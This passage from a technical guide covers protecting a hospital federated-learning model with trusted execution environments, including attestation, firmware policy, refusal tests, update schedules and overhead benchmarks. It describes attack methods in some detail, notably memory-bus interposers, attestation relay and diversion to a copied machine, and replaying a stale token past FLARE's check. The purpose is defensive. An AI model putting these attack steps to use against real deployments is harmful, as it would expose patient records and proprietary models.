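In FLARE's on-premises arrangement, the company relies on a chip in hospital B's server to keep its network secret from the hospital. The hospital's staff can open that server at any time, and chip makers' guarantees largely exclude attacks by people with such access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that interposer attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to fix a separate attack that requires access to the motherboard.

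Cost offers little protection. The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 in batches of ten, excluding research and assembly, and the designs are public. An attacker can install the board in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software.

Most hospitals have no hardware researchers and would risk a lawsuit and their reputation by stealing a model. But one technician or outside contractor with access to the server room might be able to steal it without the hospital's involvement. Attestation at the sites still stops an administrator who would copy a file but wouldn't tamper with hardware. The company has to decide whether its network is valuable enough to attract someone more determined.

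A cloud provider's staff have physical access too. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as possible routes for an attack. But a cloud technician has to find the right server among thousands and may not control its hypervisor, while a hospital's IT administrator may run both the server room and the software. A large cloud provider also has little use for a heart-failure model and would lose customers if the theft became known.

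| | Machine at hospital B | Machine in a commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the server | The hospital's staff and contractors | The provider's staff and contractors |
| Who controls the hypervisor and BIOS | Often the same people | Often a different team |
| What a broken chip exposes | The company's network | The network, plus the hospitals' updates or uploaded records |
| Who suffers most | The company | The hospitals and their patients, if the records are there |

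Moving the training to the cloud therefore protects the network better, but it exposes patient records that were safer inside the hospital. A possible compromise is to put hospital B's machine in a locked cage at an independent data centre, which neither the hospital's nor the company's staff can enter alone. The records would still leave the hospital, but they would be on a different machine from A's and C's records.

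If the company insists on keeping the machines in the hospitals, it should send its network only to hospitals it would trust with a readable copy. It could also lock and seal the server cases so that an inspector could tell if someone had opened them, though seals don't help if the board was installed before the server arrived.

The aggregator needs the same scrutiny. If it is in the company's own building, the company's staff can physically attack the chip that protects the hospitals' updates. A neutral cloud host is better for the hospitals, even though its hardware is no stronger.

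### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A broken chip can also endanger people who never intended to use it. Attested TLS combines attestation evidence with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Hospital A could use attested TLS to check the aggregator's software before sending an update over the connection.

In a diversion attack, the connection goes to a different machine running the same software. Suppose the approved aggregator runs on machine X in the cloud, and an insider starts a copy on machine Y, whose memory they can read. Both machines have genuine chips and the approved measurement. FLARE's command-line identifier doesn't distinguish them, because the copy has the same one. A release policy that checks only the measurement would also give Y the disk key. If the insider redirects hospital A's connection to Y, they can read the hospital's update even though everything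 in the report is true.

In a relay attack, the attacker opens one connection to the genuine machine X and another to hospital A, then presents X's evidence to the hospital. The hospital checks X's evidence, but its connection ends at the attacker's computer, so it encrypts its update to the attacker.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The study tested seven ways of cryptographically tying evidence to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks.

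Sakurai is more optimistic about the stronger methods. Evidence that contains only a nonce isn't tied to a particular connection, but if it also covers the server's certificate, the attacker needs the matching private key or the chip's signing key. Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack can leak these keys, and sets aside software bugs and unknown chip flaws. That assumption may not hold in federated learning, where a malformed medical scan might give an attacker control of the training program. And the attack on Milan steals signing secrets without anyone opening the server.

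#### Which products the CVEs name

Two entries in the CVE catalogue of publicly known flaws concern such attacks. CVE-2026-100835 affects versions of Edgeless Systems' Contrast before 1.16.0. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine, provided it had the expected firmware and measurements. An attacker who could intercept traffic and had broken any one TEE machine could impersonate Contrast's coordinator or one of its workloads. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 7.4 out of 10.

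It is less clear which product CVE-2026-33697 affects. SC Media mentions it together with Contrast and Private Processing, Meta's system for WhatsApp, but doesn't specify the product. A work by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet in Sakurai's reference list describes it as a high-severity flaw in attested TLS, but the title doesn't name a product either. Contrast users should install version 1.16.0 or later, though the update may not resolve both entries.

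The Contrast flaw matters for the three hospitals because the compromised machine doesn't have to belong to the federation. In a system with the same weakness, an attacker could buy a server with a genuine chip, break its security and use its reports to pose as the aggregator. The attacker would still need to intercept the hospitals' traffic and get past any other identity checks.

#### Repairing the connection

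*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client-side check. In TLS, each side contributes a value called a key share, which both use to calculate the connection's encryption key. The client holds back its data until it has verified evidence about the server's key share, and discards the data if the check fails. Most of the TLS set-up continues during the check, and the server's software doesn't have to change.

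*PRA-TLS* (2026) covers the opposite direction, where a program in a TEE checks the client that connects to it. The aggregator could use a similar check on a hospital's site. The team modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, and confirmed that a client can't pass off another machine's evidence as its own. The proof covers only the protocol, so it doesn't protect against a chip that signs false reports.

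The IETF's SEAT working group is also building formal verification into its standards, according to SC Media. One draft sends the evidence after TLS set-up, which Sakurai expects to prevent relay attacks. These repairs alone don't prevent diversion to machine Y, because Y's evidence does belong to Y's connection, so the hospital also has to know which machine it wants.

When the company replaces FLARE's published AMD check, it should also tie each report to the connection's key.

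### How well the replies work

#### Minimum firmware versions

A verifier can refuse chips with old firmware. On AMD machines this requirement is hard to evade, because the signing key depends on the firmware version. The chip starts with a root secret $S_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

$$S_{v-1} = H(S_v)$$

Version 10 of the firmware receives a key made from $S_{10}$. It can hash $S_{10}$ to get $S_9$, but it can't reverse the hash to get $S_{11}$, so an attacker who breaks version 10 still can't sign a report as version 11. AMD applies this calculation in turn to the security processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode.

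Once a complete fix is available, requiring the new version should therefore exclude machines still vulnerable to Mior or Skyfall, if the fix raises one of these numbers. Until a complete fix is available, the requirement doesn't help. For Mior, AMD dated one part of the fix August 2026 but planned the platform firmware for December, after the attack became public. How quickly hospitals can install such updates belongs in the federation's maintenance plan.

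On Milan, an attacker with the root secret can calculate the key for every firmware version, and so can produce a report that lists the newest version while the chip runs something else. Requiring a minimum version doesn't stop interposer attacks either, because the weakness is in the hardware.

#### Revocation

The chip maker can revoke a broken chip's certificate, but someone has to report the chip first, and the maker may take time to act. Sakurai's system lets the organisation that owns the machines withdraw its own approval immediately. Checking the system's revocation list added less than a millisecond.

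Revocation works well for a stolen server or a machine that a hospital has sold. It is less useful against a secret attack, because nobody knows which chip to revoke. In DDRop's attack on TDX, the host can restore the original data after copying the victim's memory, which leaves the machine's attestation status unchanged. If a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, the federation would have to revoke all of them and buy new servers.

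#### Tying evidence to a known machine or place

In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips' unique identifiers. The verifier checks the ordinary evidence, then checks that the identifier in it matches one the organisation certified. An attacker using a signing key stolen from another chip fails this second check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that other chip's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

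There are several alternatives:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Meant for cloud providers, and only for AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | Needs that chip; its signed report takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
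| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | Needs costly checks of each machine's location and a majority vote |

With only four machines, the federation could list their chip identifiers in its policies and update the list whenever it replaces a server. This would stop the diversion to machine Y and the outsider with a server at home.

It doesn't protect the company from hospital B, because the approved chip is in the hospital's own server room. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A hospital's certificate would confirm that the machine belongs to the hospital, which the company already knew. A cloud provider's certificate is more useful for the aggregator, because the hospitals want to know that the machine is in a guarded data centre.

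#### Evidence from two vendors

Reports from an AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor cover different parts of the machine, so asking for both doesn't check the same software twice. If hospital B can read the AMD processor's memory, a good report from the graphics processor doesn't protect the data in that memory.

Using chips from two vendors helps more if neither machine ever has the whole secret. Suppose hospital A's update is the number 12 and all sums wrap round at 100. The hospital could send 87 to an aggregator with an AMD chip and 25 to one with an Intel chip, since 87 + 25 = 112, which wraps round to 12. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives, and the two combine only their totals. Someone who breaks one chip sees only random-looking shares.

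The machines should be in different places under different administrators, because DDRop affects both makers. This method works for adding updates, but it doesn't easily extend to training a network, because ordinary training software needs all the weights on one machine. It therefore does little to protect the company's network at the sites.

#### Designs without secrets

Exclaves don't hide the company's network, but they hold no software secrets, so Skyfall alone wouldn't let anyone forge ExclaveFL's records. However, an attacker who can make a chip sign false reports can produce a record of training that never happened.

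### After someone discloses a forged-report flaw

Suppose the company sent its network to hospital B in May 2026, and the hospital installs the complete fix for Mior in December. The company should assume that the network was exposed for all seven months, because Mior also worked on older firmware and someone else may have found it before the November announcement. The company can't rule out an attack by checking the verifier's logs, since a forged report can look exactly like a genuine one.

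Unless other evidence rules out an attack, the company should treat these things as lost:

- **The network:** every version it sent to an affected machine, or to any machine whose evidence an affected chip could have forged. Revoking a key doesn't recall a copy.
- **Keys and credentials:** disk keys, connection keys and FLARE credentials that the software on those machines could use. The company should replace them after the fix, because an unfixed machine could leak the new ones too.
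- **The hospitals' data:** individual updates, and any uploaded records, if an attacker could have impersonated the aggregator or the training server. The company has to tell the hospitals, which may have legal duties to their patients.
- **Old proof:** signed records from affected chips no longer show on their own that a hospital followed the agreed procedure.

The company can narrow this list if the flaw needs physical access and some of the machines were in a well-guarded data centre. If the verifier also checked chip identifiers, a report from an unknown server wouldn't have passed. Someone who forges a report in December also can't use it to open data from June if the key service really deleted the keys in July, though they may have copied the data before then.

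A hospital can add privacy noise to its update on a machine it controls before sending it, and that noise still protects its patients after the cloud chip's security fails. If the hospital leaves this step to the aggregator, an attacker may read the update before the aggregator adds the noise.

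## Testing a deployment, updating it and paying for it

Before the company sends its real network, the federation should start one approved machine and then a series of deliberately wrong ones, to check that the system turns the wrong ones away. A successful training run shows only that the approved machines work together, because a federation with every check switched off would train just as well.

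NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* begins with the approved machine, which must pass attestation and receive a harmless test key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, from a 2026 guide for container clusters, lists failure cases to test: an altered image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired certificates or reference data, a wrong container setting and an attempt to open a shell. Each must "fail closed", meaning that nobody gets a key or a shell if a check fails or can't finish.

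### Refusal tests

A refusal test passes only if the refusal happens for the right reason. An offline key broker releases no keys to anyone, so testers should check that the approved code starts before and after each refusal test, and record the reason the verifier gives for the refusal. The last three tests below are additions for federated learning.

| Test | Expected result | How it could pass falsely |
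|---|---|---|
| Add a harmless line to the initial RAM disk | The machine boots and sends genuine evidence, and Trustee refuses the disk key | The change broke the image, so the machine never requested a key |
| Take the GPU out of confidential mode | The machine doesn't get the key to the company's network | The key arrived, and the training software crashed afterwards |
| Use an expired certificate | The verifier names the expired certificate and stops before key release | The tester moved the clock forward, and the encrypted connection failed first |
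| Try SSH, the console and a memory dump | Every attempt fails, even from the host | The tester tried only SSH from outside, where the hospital's firewall blocks it anyway |
| Connect an ordinary computer that isn't on the confidential list | The aggregator refuses to register it | The computer sent no attestation message at all |
| Send a stale token | The receiver rejects it as too old | The receiver had seen that token before |
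| Swap the dataset | The site stops before training and reports the wrong commitment | The new files had a different format, and the program crashed |

NVIDIA's published FLARE code would fail the test with the unlisted computer, because it lets in a computer that sends an empty list of tokens. A careless tester could miss this if the computer sends no attestation message at all, because the aggregator then shuts down with the error "No peer CC info!", which looks like a working check.

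To test a stale token, the tester should collect a hardware report and wait a day before sending it for the first time. FLARE's AMD check catches repeated reports but not old ones, so the day-old report would pass despite the 100-second lifetime in NVIDIA's sample settings.

The dataset test needs a copy of the records with one patient's age changed. NVIDIA puts user data on a separate disk that the measurement doesn't cover, so FLARE alone would train on the altered copy without raising an error. The site can reject the copy only if the federation has added dataset commitments.

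### Replacing an approved version

A one-line security fix to the image changes its measurement, so the company and the hospitals have to review the change and approve new reference values. The review will usually take longer than building the images, which takes FLARE about 1,000 seconds per image, or a little over an hour for all four machines.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends that the verifier accept both the old and the new version during a routine update, so that machines that haven't updated yet don't fail their next check. Once every machine has updated, the operator withdraws the old version's reference value. If the update fails, the operator withdraws the new version's.

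The overlap is riskier when the old version has a security flaw. As long as the policy accepts that version, an administrator can restart it, even at a hospital that has already updated. Rolling back also restores the flaw. The federation therefore has to set a fixed date for withdrawing the old value and restart any machine still running the old image.

A fix to an AMD chip's firmware doesn't change the image's measurement, so the federation requires the fix by raising the minimum firmware version in its policy. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, GPU attestation fails if the verifier finds no reference value for the installed driver or firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that operators can't downgrade one GPU firmware package from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. It is safest to try such an update on a spare machine first.

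Chip makers' default deadlines for enforcing security fixes may be too long for a valuable model. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a set of TDX flaws that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026. A verifier that uses Intel's default reference data won't enforce the fixes until 10 February 2027, but it can enforce them at once by requesting the "early" data. Intel introduced grace periods because an immediate cut-off could deny service to many machines whose owners hadn't had a chance to update.

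Fortanix, which sells attestation and key-management services, objects that an infrastructure provider could delay patches for 12 months and the workload's owner couldn't tell. But strict enforcement can also go wrong. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, explains that machines checked against the early data were once required to have a BIOS update when a simpler update should have been enough. A federation can set its own deadline between these extremes because Intel's verifier reports enough detail about a machine's patches to support a custom rule.

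### One urgent fix at three hospitals

Suppose AMD announces an urgent firmware fix that requires a BIOS update and a restart. Hospitals A and B can get the update at once, but the maker of hospital C's server needs three weeks to release it.

| Day | Step | Firmware the policy accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The federation lists the affected machines | Old or new |
| 1 | The company installs the fix on a spare machine and repeats the refusal tests | Old or new |
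| 2 | All four parties sign a new minimum version that takes effect on day 7 | Old or new |
| 3 | The cloud provider updates the aggregator, and hospital A updates its site | Old or new |
| 5 | Hospital B updates its site | Old or new |
| 7 | The federation withdraws the old version and replaces the keys of updated machines | New only |
| 21 | Hospital C updates, gets new keys, passes the tests and rejoins | New only |

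If the federation waits for hospital C, an attacker has 21 days to exploit the flaw instead of seven. Even seven days may be too long for a secret network, because an attacker needs to steal it only once. A company that fears a determined thief should stop sending the network on day 0 and wait for the fix.

Cutting off hospital C on day 7 would deprive the model of a third of its training data for two weeks if C holds 200 of the federation's 600 records. With only two hospitals left, A and B could also work out each other's updates. Unless both add privacy noise before sending, the better choice is to pause everything until day 21, since a readmission model can probably wait two weeks. A federation of ten hospitals could more safely continue without one of them.

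### When a check fails or a service goes down

FLARE shuts down when a check fails or a machine doesn't respond, so a small network fault can cause a shutdown. With four machines and a check every 120 seconds, each machine requests tokens from the other three about 720 times a day, for a total of 8,640 requests. If one request in 100,000 times out, a machine shuts down about every 12 days. At the default interval of 600 seconds, this would happen about every 58 days.

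NVIDIA's sample configuration is set to stop only the job when a check fails, but the published code that performs the checks has no such option and shuts down the system. An earlier NVIDIA version let the operator choose. The federation should disconnect one site during a trial job to find out what its version does.

If the key broker goes down, training can continue until a machine has to restart. NVIDIA's template leaves it to the operator to set up a standby for Trustee. The federation should put a second copy of the broker in another building, protect it as carefully as the original, and test the backup of the keys, because the data on a disk can't be recovered if every copy of its key is lost.

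The GPU check depends on outside data too. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that GPU reference data must be reachable during attestation, or stored beforehand at sites without internet access. A refusal doesn't always mean tampering. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known fault in which the GPU check may report a mismatched measurement.

Whether to stop or continue should depend on what failed:

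| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| A site sends a wrong measurement or an invalid signature | Stop all jobs and investigate |
| The aggregator fails its check | Stop all jobs, because it handles everyone's updates |
| A site doesn't answer | Retry, then continue without it if enough sites remain |
| The key broker is offline | Let running jobs finish, and wait before restarting anything |

The federation needs enough remaining sites to hide each hospital's update, even if some of the other hospitals pool theirs. The patients at those sites should also resemble those the model will serve. Losing the only children's hospital may matter more than losing two similar general hospitals. An attacker who can cut network connections can choose which sites remain, so the federation should put the minimum number of sites in the measured settings, where an operator can't lower it during an outage.

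NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to restart or replace a virtual machine in an emergency, but not to bypass the key policy, even if staff want to skip attestation to get the machine running again. If the repair changes anything the measurement covers, the parties must approve the new value before the broker releases keys again.

### What confidential training costs

Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, timed a set-up much like the three hospitals'. One aggregator and three sites, each on its own server, trained two image-recognition networks for 100 rounds without GPUs. Casella trained each network unprotected, then in Intel TDX virtual machines, and then in TDX virtual machines with TLS-encrypted connections.

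| Network and image collection | Unprotected | TDX | TDX and TLS | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 60 min | 65 min | 68 min | 13% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 70 min | 78 min | 86 min | 23% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60 min | 71 min | 75 min | 25% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MNIST | 53 min | 76 min | 78 min | 47% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-10 | 57 min | 67 min | 71 min | 25% |
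| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-100 | 58 min | 67 min | 72 min | 24% |

Tests on the older Intel SGX, also with TLS, took 60 to 110 percent longer than their own unprotected baseline. They ran on older servers, so only the percentages are comparable.

Casella summarises the results in a simple formula:

$$T = T_{\text{base}}\,(1 + C_{\text{TDX}} + C_{\text{TLS}})$$

For ResNet-18, the fitted overheads are 0.126 for TDX and 0.079 for TLS, so a 60-minute job would take about 72 minutes. For MobileNet they are 0.245 and 0.065, so the same job would take about 79 minutes. Casella suggests that MobileNet slows down more because it has three times as many layers, which OpenFL sends one by one, and because its operations may suit the hardware less well. But much of the difference comes from one run, on MNIST, where TDX alone slowed MobileNet by 43 percent. On the other two datasets, TDX slowed it by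 16 and 18 percent, which is within ResNet-18's range.

#### Graphics processors

Confidential mode barely slows the calculations inside a GPU. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 without it. A simulated step of a language model, with about 181 commands, took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the commands and sent them as one, the step took only 4 percent longer.

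Training a large model on several GPUs adds encrypted traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid measured this on eight B200 GPUs. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs AI models in TEEs, tested fine-tuning on other eight-GPU machines for *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). The table converts the throughput losses they measured into extra time.

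| Training job on eight GPUs | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Large model, 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 22–27% | Verma and Drean |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 42–48% | Verma and Drean |

LoRA reduces the computation in each step but still needs much of the same communication, so the overhead is a larger share of the total time. A LoRA job that takes 100 hours without protection could take nearly 150. Verma and Drean ran each training job only once per mode, and the two teams used different models and software, so these figures are a rough guide.

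Exchanging gradients in many small messages can make training on protected GPUs much slower. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long to train on four protected GPUs as it did without protection. Sending the gradients in larger batches reduced this to 3.03 times.

The jobs with the most overhead are therefore those that do little calculation between messages, such as light fine-tuning and models spread over more GPUs than they need. The hospitals' readmission network is probably small enough for one GPU or an ordinary processor, which avoids GPU-to-GPU traffic. Signed records of each task, as in ExclaveFL, would add moderate overhead. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long start-up or attestation takes, so the federation should time both, as NVIDIA's template recommends.

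### Records for a later dispute

For every attestation and key release, NVIDIA recommends logging the machine's identity, image version, measurement, policy version, decision, time, verifier and reason for any failure. Keys, model weights and patient data stay out of the log. A dispute between the company and a hospital needs more than this:

| Party | What to keep |
|---|---|
| The company | Source code and build inputs for each image; which version of the network it sent to which machine, and when |
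| Each hospital | Its review notes and approvals; its dataset commitments and the random numbers behind them; firmware update dates; visits to the server room |
| The aggregator's operator | The sites in each round; hashes of the updates and results; the machine's patch history |
| The operator of the verifier and key broker | The original signed evidence with its nonces and certificates; the reference values and policies in force; every key release and refusal |

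The original evidence matters because a log entry marked "passed" doesn't prove that the check passed. An outside expert can repeat the check with the signed report and the policy from that day. The parties should also keep the chip maker's reference data from that day, because the maker publishes new data after each flaw is found.

Approvals need signatures too. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* describes a system for services that several organisations run together, in which members sign their requests and a shared ledger records every proposal and vote. The three hospitals could get much the same result by signing each policy change and each keeping a copy. They could also have an outside service timestamp a hash of the logs every week. If researchers later show how to forge a chip's reports, the timestamp proves that a report is older than their announcement, though an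 attacker may have known the method earlier.

Suppose the company finds its network for sale in June and accuses hospital B. The records show that B's machine was running the approved image on the old firmware when it received the key on day 4 of the firmware update. They also contain the company's signature on the policy that accepted the old firmware until day 7. B may still have leaked the network, but the company can't claim that B broke the rules by running the old firmware that day.
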